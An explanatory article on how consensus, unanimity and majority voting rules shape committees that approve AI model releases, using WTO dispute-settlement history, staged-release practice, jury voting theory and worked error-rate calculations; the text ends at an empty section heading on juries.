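# Consensus rules in committees that approve AI releases

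## What a consensus rule is and what approving an AI release involves

A consensus rule is a voting rule under which a committee acts only if no member objects. International organisations, regulators and company boards use such rules, often because each member has interests that it does not want the others to override by vote. The drawback is that a single member can stop the committee from acting if nobody has the power to overrule that member. The people waiting for a decision then have to work out how the lack of one affects them.

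Governments and companies can run into this problem when they decide whether to release a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the best ones available. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of one new model while the Commerce Department put an export control order on Anthropic, and AI companies were unsure which agency was in charge, as Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). Suppose several agencies had to agree before such a model could be released, one of them objected, and nobody could break the tie. If the company knew only that the agencies decide by consensus, it could not tell whether it was allowed to release the model.

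### The voting rules in a committee of five

A company asks a hypothetical committee of five officials, Ada (the chair), Ben, Carla, Dan and Erin, to let it release a new model. The committee has a quorum of three, meaning at least three members must be present for a decision to count.

Under majority rule, the proposal passes if more members vote for it than against it. If four officials vote yes and Erin votes no, the company gets its approval. Under a consensus rule, Erin can stop the proposal by objecting, but if she dislikes it and stays silent, it passes. A unanimity rule is stricter because every member must vote yes, so Erin can stop the release by abstaining. The difference between consensus and unanimity matters most for an official who has doubts but no firm position, or whose superiors have not yet approved one.

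The World Trade Organization (WTO), through which 166 members make and enforce trade rules, defines consensus precisely. Under its *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a decision has consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. Because only members who are present can object, the other four can go ahead without Erin if she is off sick. But if the quorum were five instead of three, she could block any decision by not attending.

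Under another rule, reverse consensus (trade lawyers usually call it negative consensus), a proposal passes unless every member agrees to reject it, so the company needs the support of only one member. The table shows the result under each rule for five possible votes.

| Vote on allowing the release | Majority | Consensus | Unanimity | Reverse consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 yes, 1 abstains | passes | passes | no decision | passes |
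| 4 yes, 1 no | passes | no decision | no decision | passes |
| 2 yes, 2 no, 1 abstains | tie | no decision | no decision | passes |
| 1 yes, 4 no | fails | no decision | no decision | passes |
| 5 no | fails | fails | fails | fails |

A veto is one member's power to stop a proposal. Some committees give only one member a veto, while a consensus rule gives one to every member. A casting vote is the chair's power to decide when the members are evenly split. Ada could use one to settle the tie in the majority column, but under a consensus rule it would not help her against Erin's objection. The exception is if the rules also let the chair overrule an objection, in which case the committee no longer really runs on consensus.

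A committee is in deadlock when its own rules provide no way to resolve a disagreement. It can leave the question undecided or pass it to a higher official or body, which is called escalation. If Erin is withholding her agreement to win a concession, such as a bigger role for her agency in testing, rather than because of concerns about the model, she is a hold-out. Her colleagues may find it hard to tell whether she is holding out or sincerely objecting.

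### What the voting rule leaves open

The consensus column shows no decision for both a four-to-one vote in favour and a four-to-one vote against. The effect on the company depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if the committee decides nothing.

If the law forbids release without the committee's approval, no decision means no release, so Erin alone can block it. If the company may instead release the model unless the committee decides by consensus to stop it, no decision means release, so Ada alone can prevent the other four from stopping it. The people, their opinions, and the requirement that nobody object are the same in both cases. Reverse consensus on allowing a release can therefore be seen as an ordinary consensus rule on forbidding it.

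In *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (2005) wrote rules that state what happens if they are not met. Her rule for trade between households is that all parties must agree "or else the exchange does not occur". Where nobody has made a rule, she wrote, people in a legal system that presumes freedom may do anything physically possible, while other systems presume most things forbidden. A developer in a country with no licensing law for AI is under the first kind of system, so it can release a new model if officials there fail to agree on a response.

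A committee also needs a deadline, because a default outcome takes effect only once somebody can establish that the committee has failed to decide. Without a deadline, if the company has to wait for a decision, Erin can block the release without voting against it by repeatedly asking for more tests. A deadline also changes the bargaining, because members who prefer the default outcome can wait as the date approaches, while the others have to offer them concessions.

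Someone also has to decide who, if anyone, takes over after a deadlock, such as a minister, a court or the head of the company. This choice affects the committee's discussions well before any deadlock, because an official who expects the minister to take her side has little reason to compromise.

### The World Trade Organization

Two steps of the WTO's dispute procedure have had opposite default outcomes, and one of those steps has been stuck since 2019. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel, normally of three people, hears the case and writes a report. The report takes effect when the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes all members, adopts it.

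Under the earlier system, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), members needed a positive consensus both to set up a panel and to adopt its report. A country that had lost could therefore block the ruling against it. *Anatomy of the WTO Impasse* gives this weakness as one reason for the later reform. According to *Arrested Norm Development*, the European Economic Community admitted in 1988 that it might seem "illogical" for a party to a dispute to have a veto over the report.

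Since 1995 the default has been reversed. The Dispute Settlement Body must adopt a panel report within 60 days of its circulation unless a party appeals or every member agrees to reject it. For a report on an appeal, the limit is 30 days. Adoption is nearly automatic, because the winning country would have to agree to reject a report in its favor. The drafters also included rules to prevent stalling. If no meeting is scheduled within the period, members must hold one to consider the report. If the parties cannot agree on the members of a panel within 20 days, either party can ask the WTO's director-general to choose them.

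These rules still bind large countries. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that on 24 November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on new US duties and the United States objected. Under the treaty, that objection can delay the panel only until the next meeting at which Brazil asks for it.

Appeals go to a standing Appellate Body of seven people, three of whom hear each case. The Dispute Settlement Body appoints them by ordinary positive consensus. The treaty obliges WTO members to fill vacancies as they arise but gives nobody the power to do so over an objection. The United States refused proposals to fill the seats, and on 10 December 2019 two more terms expired, leaving one person on the Appellate Body, too few to hear a case. *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020) describes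 the refusals as pressure on the WTO to reform the body.

At the November 2026 meeting, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body, and the United States again declined to support it. US officials argue that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and they say they have identified 56 examples of this from 2000 to 2019. Some other members share part of that concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*. So the United States seems to be both a sincere objector and a hold-out, and the consensus rule lets either kind of member block a decision.

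The blocked appointments have undone much of the 1995 reform. The Dispute Settlement Body cannot consider a report for adoption until any appeal is complete, and no appeal can be completed while the Appellate Body is not functioning. A losing country can therefore appeal a ruling and block its adoption indefinitely, a power very close to the old GATT veto. The United States did this itself in February 2026, when it appealed a panel ruling on tax credits under its Inflation Reduction Act (Kanth, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, 2026).

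A smaller gap of the same sort is that members adopt each meeting's agenda by consensus. The United States once blocked the agenda of a meeting that was due to set up a panel for Venezuela. Van den Bossche (2025), in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, counts this among the abuses of the practice. As a former chair of the Appellate Body, Van den Bossche is not neutral, but how the block worked is undisputed. Without an agenda the meeting did not take place, so reverse consensus was never applied.

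Parts of the system still work. By March 2026, 61 members had joined an interim arrangement under which they take appeals against each other to arbitration, and two appeals had gone through it, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Over the previous two years, members had also adopted five panel reports without any appeal. But these routes depend on the losing side's willingness to use them, which the 1995 rules had made unnecessary.

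The WTO's founding agreement lets members vote when they cannot reach consensus, but it does not extend that option to the Dispute Settlement Body, and elsewhere members almost never use it. Van den Bossche argues that they avoid voting because they value consensus. It gives small countries an equal voice, at least in theory, and countries are unlikely to comply with majority decisions that go against their vital interests. He is much more critical of how members use consensus. In 2024 India blocked the addition of an investment agreement that 126 members had negotiated and that would have bound only them. India objects on principle to negotiations that not all members have approved, but it was also holding out for members to deal first with older issues of concern to developing countries.

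WTO members were still arguing about the consensus rule in July 2026. South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) explains that new rules of procedure could introduce notice periods, silence procedures (a proposal passes unless somebody objects by a set date) and the referral of deadlocked matters, but could not change the consensus standard itself. Members would therefore keep their vetoes under such reforms.

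### The stages of an AI release

Developers often release an AI model in stages, so a committee that reaches no decision may leave the model partly released. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Four stages are enough to describe most release approvals: use inside the company, access for trusted partners, public access through the company's servers, and publication of the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

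Internal use comes before release in the strict sense, because nobody outside the developer has access yet. The company can switch the model off at any time, although any code or research it has already produced will remain. Outside reviewers have little information at this stage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that current rules require minimal disclosure about internal use and that most obligations begin when a company releases a system externally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report what the model can do, how staff use it, which safety measures apply and who is responsible for oversight. Some of this information could go into the private reports that new rules in California, New York and the European Union require. A committee with authority only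 over release cannot stop internal use, so the company can keep using a model even if the committee blocks its release.

The next step is to give a small group of outsiders access. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this with new models in June 2026, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends gradual release because the model stays on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can update it or shut it down with little disruption, and because an undetected flaw reaches fewer people. A reviewer can ask for test results before the first partner gets access, and for the partners' findings before the group grows. A reviewer can also ask who the partners are. OpenAI shared details of its partners with the US authorities, according to TechCentral's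 *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

With public access through servers, anyone can sign up, but the model still stays on the company's machines. Reviewers can therefore demand measures that keep working after release, such as identity checks on users, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring for abuse. They can also demand withdrawal, which is fast but can be blunt. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable two models after receiving a directive on 12 June 2026. The directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off every customer to comply. Withdrawal also does not undo anything that users have already done with a model.

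Publishing the weights is different because nobody can take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a developer can always open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Once the weights are out, the developer cannot see who uses the model or for what, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge before release, but others have broken leading versions of this technique by retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

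A reviewer therefore has to make every important demand before publication. Tse and colleagues would allow full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the original model and for versions that somebody has maliciously retrained, so a reviewer would want tests of both. A reviewer involved early enough can also ask the developer to filter hazardous material out of the training data, which they rate as one of the most durable defences. After publication, the websites that host the weights and the companies that build on them have most of the remaining control.

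If a committee wrongly approves public access through servers, it can correct the error once somebody notices, at least for future use, but it cannot undo a mistaken release of the weights. The committee can later reverse a mistaken refusal to release the weights, though researchers and users lose the benefits of an open model in the meantime. This is a fairly strong reason to make "no release" the default outcome for weights, but the case for the same default at the earlier stages is weaker.

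It also gives a divided committee more to agree on. Tse and colleagues argue that the question is often which channel to use rather than whether to release, citing GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through servers, and became downloadable only after safety evaluations. Erin might object to releasing the weights but not to giving twenty trusted partners access. But if a committee only ever considers the next small step, small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each increase looks acceptable.

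## How the voting rule changes the chance of a wrong decision

A committee can approve a model that it should have stopped (a false approval) or stop one that it should have approved (a false block). Requiring more members to vote for approval makes false approvals rarer and false blocks more common. The size of each effect depends on how accurate the reviewers are, and even more on whether they form their judgments separately.

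### Five independent reviewers

Suppose Ada, Ben, Carla, Dan and Erin each test a model on their own and then vote yes or no. Each approves an unsafe model with probability 0.4 and a safe one with probability 0.9. These hypothetical figures describe reviewers who are useful but far from perfect. Nobody abstains, so consensus is the same as unanimity, and a model that fails the vote is not released.

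If all five members must approve, an unsafe model gets through only when all five wrongly approve it, which happens with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But a safe model also needs all five approvals, and it gets them with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the committee rejects about 41% of safe models.

Under a three-of-five majority rule, a model's chance of passing is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five approvals. For an unsafe model that is 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010, or about 32%. For a safe one it is 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590, or about 99%. The majority is therefore better than a single reviewer at both rejecting unsafe models and approving safe ones, an effect that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Unanimity is much better than a single reviewer at rejecting unsafe models but much worse at approving safe ones.

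The table applies four rules to 1,000 models, of which 50 (5%) are unsafe.

| Approvals needed | Unsafe models passed | Safe models passed | False approvals | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 92% | over 99.9% | 46.1 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 32% | 99% | 15.9 | 8 |
| 4 of 5 | 9% | 92% | 4.4 | 77 |
| 5 of 5 | 1% | 59% | 0.5 | 389 |

Moving from majority to unanimity prevents about 15.4 false approvals and causes about 381 extra false blocks. Unanimity is therefore better only if the average false approval does more than about 25 times (381 ÷ 15.4) as much harm as the average false block.

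This break-even ratio depends heavily on u, the share of models that are unsafe. It equals 1.31 × (1 − u)/u. If 1% are unsafe, a false approval has to be about 130 times as bad as a false block before unanimity is worthwhile, and if 20% are unsafe, only about 5 times. The ratio also depends on the quality of the reviewers, because unanimity mostly compensates for weak ones. If better tests cut each reviewer's chance of approving an unsafe model from 40% to 10%, a majority vote passes fewer than 1% of unsafe models, and the break-even ratio (with 5% unsafe) rises to about 890.

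A five-member committee can also require four votes, which lets it approve a release despite one dissent. With the original numbers, this rule is best when H is between 6 and 81 times C. A simple majority is better at lower ratios, and unanimity is better at higher ones.

All of this assumes that a model is not released unless the committee approves it. If models are released by default, a consensus rule gives very little protection. The committee stops an unsafe model only when all five members reject it, which happens with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so about 92% of unsafe models are released.

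### When the reviewers rely on the same tests

The 1% figure comes from multiplying five probabilities together, which is valid only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If all five instead read the same report from the same testing team and draw the same conclusion, they act as one reviewer. Unsafe models then pass 40% of the time and safe ones 90% of the time, under any of the four rules in the table. A company or minister who saw only the five approvals might take them for strong evidence.

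Even if the five reviewers share a single judgment in only a quarter of cases and judge independently in the rest, unanimity passes about 11% of unsafe models, ten times the original figure. The break-even ratio stays at 25 because the rules can give different results only when the reviewers judge independently. But the reviewers judge independently less often, so unanimity prevents fewer false approvals than it would if they always did.

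Two truly independent reviewers who must both approve pass 16% of unsafe models and 81% of safe ones. They are much better at catching unsafe models than five people who rely on one set of tests. So it seems worth asking how many separate investigations the votes are based on before debating the voting rule.

### Strategic voting under unanimity

So far we have assumed that each reviewer votes according to her own results. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that rational people will often not vote this way under a unanimity rule, even if they all want the same thing. They wrote about juries that need every vote to convict. For a release committee, convicting an innocent defendant corresponds to approving an unsafe model.

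Suppose all five reviewers think a false approval is 50 times as bad as a false block. They should then block any model with more than about a 2% chance of being unsafe. One reviewer, Erin, started from a 5% chance that the model was unsafe, and then her tests went badly. A bad result is six times as likely for an unsafe model (60%) as for a safe one (10%), so she now puts the chance at 24%. That is far above 2%, so on her own evidence she should clearly vote no.

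But her vote matters only if the other four all approve, because a single no vote blocks the model. If the others are voting on their results, four approvals mean that four sets of tests went well. Those four good results and her bad one put the chance that the model is unsafe at 1.2%, which is below her 2% limit, so she should vote yes.

Her colleagues can reason the same way. If they all therefore always voted yes, Erin would learn nothing from their approvals. Her estimate would return to 24%, and she should vote no. With these numbers, in the stable outcome (a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only her own behaviour), a reviewer whose tests went badly votes yes about 9% of the time, and the committee passes 2% of unsafe models and 62% of safe ones.

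That doubles the number of false approvals. But by the reviewers' own 50-to-1 standard, the committee does slightly better than with honest voting, because it also blocks fewer safe models. The problem is clearer in a larger group. Under unanimity, twenty reviewers who vote honestly would pass almost no unsafe models, but only 12% of safe ones. If they vote strategically, they would pass 3% of unsafe models and 59% of safe ones. A rule requiring 15 approvals out of 20 would pass 0.2% of unsafe models and 99% of safe ones, and no reviewer would have a reason to vote against her own results. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same pattern for juries, where unanimity produced more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals than many other rules.

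Erin's argument for ignoring her doubts depends on her colleagues having judged the model independently. If the other four all relied on the same set of tests, their four approvals provide only as much evidence as one. The chance that the model is unsafe is then 12%, ten times higher than if the approvals were independent, and she should vote no. A reviewer who does not know why her colleagues are confident has good reason to keep her objection.

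Perhaps few officials do this calculation. They may also have other motives, such as not wanting their own names on a bad decision. Chen raises this complication for the theory in *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002). Still, the less formal version of the reasoning is familiar: "everyone else is happy, so I'm probably missing something." *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports that laboratory subjects often vote against their own evidence under unanimity.

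### What discussion changes

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors vote without talking to each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) separately adds two features of real juries, communication before the vote and the possibility of a mistrial. With either one, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

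Coughlan models communication as a straw poll. If the five reviewers report their results before voting and only Erin's are bad, everyone, including Erin, can calculate that the chance the model is unsafe is 1.2%, and everyone votes yes. If two results are bad, the chance is 14% and everyone votes no. Because the reviewers agree about the stakes and have the same evidence, the committee behaves as if it had a four-of-five rule, whatever its formal rule is. It passes 9% of unsafe models rather than 1%, which all five consider an acceptable trade-off at stakes of 50 to 1. So a unanimous yes vote after a frank discussion does not mean that all five sets of tests went well.

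A jury that cannot agree on either verdict produces a mistrial, not an acquittal, and the state can try the defendant again. A juror who alone doubts the defendant's guilt therefore only causes a delay, and her vote can also matter when all the others want to acquit. Both facts give her less reason to discount her doubts. A release committee could get some of the same benefit by sending a disputed model to new testers instead of rejecting it.

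Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, go further and allow any form of discussion, public or private, in any number of rounds. They prove that every voting rule except unanimity then makes the same set of outcomes possible. Members can reach any of these outcomes under any of these rules by settling the decision in discussion and then all voting for it. No member gains by voting differently, because one vote cannot change the result. Under unanimity one vote can change it, so some of these agreements no longer hold and fewer outcomes are possible.

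This result describes what committees could do, and does not imply that they would do the same thing under each rule. Members might settle on a good outcome under one rule and a bad one under another. Gerardi and Yariv also point out that a member might vote for the option she likes least because her vote makes no difference. They show that the result holds without such votes if no member is a "blind partisan" who wants one outcome regardless of the evidence. Courts try to remove such people from juries, but an agency may well send one to a committee.

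When members disagree about how much risk to accept, a unanimity rule can also discourage them from sharing what they know. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) shows why, using an example with three jurors of two types that carries over easily to reviewers. A cautious reviewer approves only if all three sets of tests went well, while a keen one approves if at least one set did.

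Suppose Carla is keen, her tests went badly, and the committee must approve releases unanimously. If she tells the others that her tests went well, her lie changes the outcome only if both other results are good and at least one colleague is cautious. In that case two of the three results are good, which is enough for Carla, so lying gets her the approval she wants. If the others' results turn out to be bad, she can still veto the release, so exaggerating carries no risk for her.

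Under majority rule she does run a risk, provided that she is unsure what type her colleagues are. If both are cautious and have good results, the lie helps her as before. But if both are keen and have bad results, her invented good result persuades them to approve a model that even Carla would want to stop, and they can outvote her. Honesty is better if the second case is likely enough. Let q be the probability that a colleague is cautious and p the probability that a test gives the right result. When safe and unsafe models are equally common, the condition for Carla to report honestly is

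((1 − q)/q)² ≥ p(1 − p) / (p³ + (1 − p)³).

A committee member always reports honestly if her colleagues are as likely to be keen as cautious. If 60% of them are cautious, she reports honestly as long as the tests are right at least 74% of the time.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen then prove a general version. Under unanimity, full sharing is possible only if everyone knows that all the members would always agree on the right decision given the same evidence. If full sharing is possible under unanimity, it is possible under every other rule. In the three-person example, cautious reviewers have no reason to lie, so the information a release committee would lose is bad news held by members who want to approve.

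Majority rule's advantage depends on members not knowing each other's leanings, so it is only a partial solution. Coughlan's analysis implies that no voting rule guarantees honest discussion when leanings are known and differ. Officials who represent agencies usually know roughly where the other agencies stand. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that making members declare their biases before a debate, which would increase transparency, works against full sharing of information.

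The problem may be smaller in practice, for at least two reasons. First, these models assume that nobody can check what a member says, but a reviewer can ask Carla for her test logs. A committee that requires members to share their raw results removes most of her opportunity to lie. Second, whether full sharing is possible depends on assumptions about the evidence. *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013) uses a different model of how members' information fits together, and finds that full sharing can be an equilibrium even if the members may still disagree afterwards.

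*Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, provides the most favourable result for consensus. In their model, a committee can keep collecting information instead of voting, and rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. Majority rule makes it easier for impatient members to end deliberation early. The model seems to fit a committee on AI releases better than a jury model with fixed evidence would, because the committee can nearly always order more tests. However, the greater accuracy comes from deliberating for longer, and delay has its own disadvantages.

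### The cost of agreeing and the cost of being overruled

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock describe this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They ask which voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing which decisions will come up. The person faces external costs (the losses that other people's decisions impose on her) and decision-making costs (the time and effort she spends reaching agreement).

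External costs fall as more people have to agree, because the group can do fewer things against a member's wishes. Under unanimity they reach zero, since she can veto anything that would hurt her. Decision-making costs rise, slowly at first and then very steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimises the sum of the two, and in a group of any size it will usually require less than full agreement. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* makes an exception for decisions that could severely harm an individual, such as changes to property rights, because a person may gladly accept slow decisions there in exchange for something close to a veto.

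Publishing a dangerous model's weights fits that exceptional category only partly. Publication is irreversible, which supports including it, but the rule reduces external costs to zero only for people whose consent it requires. Five officials with vetoes can protect their agencies, but the committee includes neither the members of the public whom an unsafe model could harm nor the users who would benefit from a safe one.

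The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise steeply near unanimity because members can hold out. If a proposal needs three votes out of five and Dan asks for too much, his colleagues can turn to Erin instead. If it needs all five, nobody can replace him, and any member can try to capture the whole benefit of the agreement by withholding consent. Buchanan and Tullock expected members' rewards to be "directly proportionate to their stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness". They thought that large groups would normally find agreement almost impossible under such a rule.

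Even a small relaxation of a unanimity rule makes approval easier. *The Costs of Decision-Making* gives the example of cities where 20% of nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. A developer there needs consent from 80% of the owners, which is far easier to get than 100% because no single owner can block the exception.

Suppose each of the five reviewers has a 5% chance of withholding an approval she would otherwise have given, in order to win a concession. The share of safe models that pass then falls from 59% to 46% under unanimity, from 92% to 84% under the four-of-five rule, and from 99% to 98% under majority rule. These figures leave out the hours of bargaining and any concessions the others make, so they probably understate the harm.

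Group size also affects how willing people are to compromise. When two people bargain, each knows that her own stubbornness can destroy the deal and her share of it. In a larger group, each person feels less responsible for a failure and is less willing to make concessions. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that the time and effort needed to reach unanimous agreement grow with the size of the group, probably at an increasing rate.

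Splitting a decision into small steps reduces what a member can gain by holding out. In Buchanan and Tullock's model of two people trading apples for coconuts, each small exchange uses up part of the possible gain, leaving less to bargain over in the next round. A staged release should have a similar effect. An official who blocks access for twenty trusted partners can demand only a modest concession, much less than one who blocks a full public launch, because less value is at stake.

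Some members with vetoes cause more difficulty than others. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. His later book *Veto Players* argues that big changes become harder when there are more veto players or their views are further apart.

For example, suppose that 20 partner organisations have access to a model and a committee is considering how many to allow. Each member will accept any number closer to her ideal than 20 is. Carla's ideal is 100, so she accepts anything from 20 to 180. Erin's is 50, so she accepts anything from 20 to 80. If both have vetoes, they can agree on any number between 20 and 80. Giving a veto to Ada, whose ideal is 200, doesn't change this range, because she accepts every number in it. Giving one to Ben, whose ideal is 30,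 cuts the range to between 20 and 40. Giving one to Dan, whose ideal is 10, rules out any expansion.

In a disagreement of this kind, the outcome depends on the position of the member closest to the status quo, so counting vetoes can mislead. Adding an agency to a committee can also have two effects that are easy to confuse. If the agency has its own testers, it can improve the committee's information even without a veto. If it has a veto, it can narrow the committee's options even if it contributes no new information.

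Tsebelis's definition of a veto player includes groups that have to reach a decision among themselves. An official who represents her department on a committee may need approval from several offices there before she can agree, so a committee with five seats can have many more than five vetoes.

### The unilateralist's curse

Vetoes cause a further bias even when everyone is honest, wants the same thing and makes no systematic mistakes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, start from the opposite case, where any one of several people can act alone. Each estimates how much an action would benefit the world and acts if her estimate is positive. The person who acts is then the one with the most optimistic estimate, which is probably too high.

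The idea of the unilateralist's curse comes from auctions. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains that the highest bidder has often paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Bostrom and colleagues give a real example of acting alone. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all had kept it secret. The staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together, decided that publishing it would do more good than harm, and published it.

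In the mathematical version, each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the true value is −1, the action is harmful, and one person has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. It rises as more people are added, even though none of them is biased or selfish.

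If everyone has a veto, the same calculation applies with the signs reversed. An action with a true value of +1 goes ahead only if nobody underestimates it by more than 1, so five people with vetoes will block it 58% of the time. The decision rests with the most pessimistic member, whose estimate in a group of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations too low. The most optimistic member's estimate is too high by the same amount. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They acknowledge that some of these vetoes presumably reflect national interests rather than honest differences about the common good.

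A majority vote follows the middle estimate and avoids both problems. In the same five-person example, it gets the decision wrong only 3% of the time, whether the true value is −1 or +1. It works well if the members' biases are at least partly independent, which they would not be if all five officials relied on the same set of tests. Majority voting treats the two kinds of error as equally serious, so a committee that is more worried about false approvals can reasonably require a fourth vote, as in the earlier calculation.

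Where a vote is impractical, each person can correct for the curse herself. Someone who can act alone should assume that everybody else has decided against acting, and ask whether she would still go ahead. In one version of the model, the best policy is to act only if one's estimate is above 0.54 when there are two people, or above 1 when there are four. Someone with a veto should assume that all the others approve, and object only if her estimate is well below zero. Erin discounted her doubts for the same reason. Feddersen and Pesendorfer presented this reasoning as a weakness of unanimity, while Bostrom and colleagues see it as a sensible way to handle a veto. The two views are compatible, since discounting improved the five reviewers' results a little but left them well short of those a four-of-five rule would have produced.

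The main objection is that people who act alone have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably opposed leaking them. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back, so a rule against acting alone would mostly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the unilateralist's curse may have done more good than harm in the past by offsetting such pressures.

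Vetoes can be defended in a similar way. If commercial pressure or a political deadline pushes every reviewer towards approval, letting the most pessimistic reviewer decide may bring the committee closer to the right answer. This correction is crude, and it works only if at least one reviewer resists the pressure. Still, the case against consensus is weaker when committee members lean towards release than when they are neutral.

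Both forms of the curse can operate at once. Bostrom and colleagues note that where no international law applies, following national laws only shifts the problem from individual actors to countries, because the country with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it. Suppose one country's committee needs consensus to approve a release, while developers elsewhere can publish similar models freely. The most pessimistic official can then block the committee's models, but the most optimistic developer abroad can still make the capability available. An extra veto at home therefore adds less safety than the five-reviewer calculation suggests, while the loss from blocking safe models stays about the same.

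## Experiments on groups that must agree and groups without a leader

Economists and psychologists have tested much of this theory on students, mock jurors and real juries. Groups that had to agree nearly always reached agreement, and in the most direct comparison they decided about as well as groups that voted by majority. Student groups simulating a central bank did no better with a leader who could break ties than without one. But in most of the laboratory tests, the members shared a goal and all lost if they stalled, so the findings probably apply better to honest disagreements about test results than to disputes between agencies.

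### Voting against one's own evidence

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested whether people discount their doubts under unanimity. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, they put students in groups of three or six and randomly assigned each group one of two jars. The red jar held seven red balls and three blue ones, and the blue jar held seven blue and three red. Each student privately saw one ball from the group's jar and then voted on which jar it was, and everyone earned more if the group was right. Under the unanimity rule, the group's answer was "red" only if every member voted red. Choosing red corresponds to approving a model, and a student who saw a blue ball is in Erin's position after her tests went badly.

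Students who saw a blue ball and could not communicate voted red anyway about 36% of the time in groups of three, close to the 31% that the theory of strategic voting predicts. In groups of six they did so about 48% of the time, well below the predicted 65%. The students therefore adjusted their votes less to the larger group size than the theory predicts.

This gap matters for the group's decision because a wrong "red" needs six votes at once. If everyone who saw a red ball votes red, and those who saw a blue ball also vote red 65% of the time, a group of six wrongly chooses red in 19% of cases. At 48%, it does so in only 7%, about the same as an honest vote in which four of six is enough. The real groups chose red wrongly less often under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But when red is correct, a unanimous group voting at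 the 48% rate chooses it only 36% of the time, against 74% for an honest four-of-six vote. Unanimity therefore seems to work roughly as a layperson would expect, with fewer false approvals and many more false blocks.

In other sessions, the students took a non-binding straw poll before the real vote. Most of them reported their ball honestly, and the final votes largely followed the poll. Coughlan's model predicts broadly this behaviour for people who want the same thing. However, each member of a straw poll can say only "yes" or "no", so a reviewer could not explain that her test failed because of a broken script, or that the failure was the worst she had ever seen.

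### What happens when members can talk freely

*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, with and without discussion before the vote. It also varied whether the members' interests were shared or in conflict. When members could not discuss the decision, the three rules led to clearly different outcomes, in the directions the theory predicts. Discussion reduced these differences considerably and improved groups' decisions under every rule.

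The messages help explain why. Members wrote to the whole group rather than to likely allies and consistently revealed what they had seen, and the content of their messages predicted the group's choice well. Austen-Smith and Feddersen's model, in which Carla gains by exaggerating under unanimity, predicts less honesty. Perhaps most people dislike lying even when they would gain from it. If so, the result should hold up reasonably well in a real committee. But an official whose agency badly wants an AI model approved has much more reason to distort the truth than a student playing for a few dollars.

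When experimenters charged subjects for communicating, the differences between voting rules that had disappeared under free discussion came back, because only the groups that needed full agreement kept talking. A busy committee may be closer to this case. If its members are tempted to skip the discussion and just vote, a consensus rule gives them a reason to talk first.

### Evidence from juries

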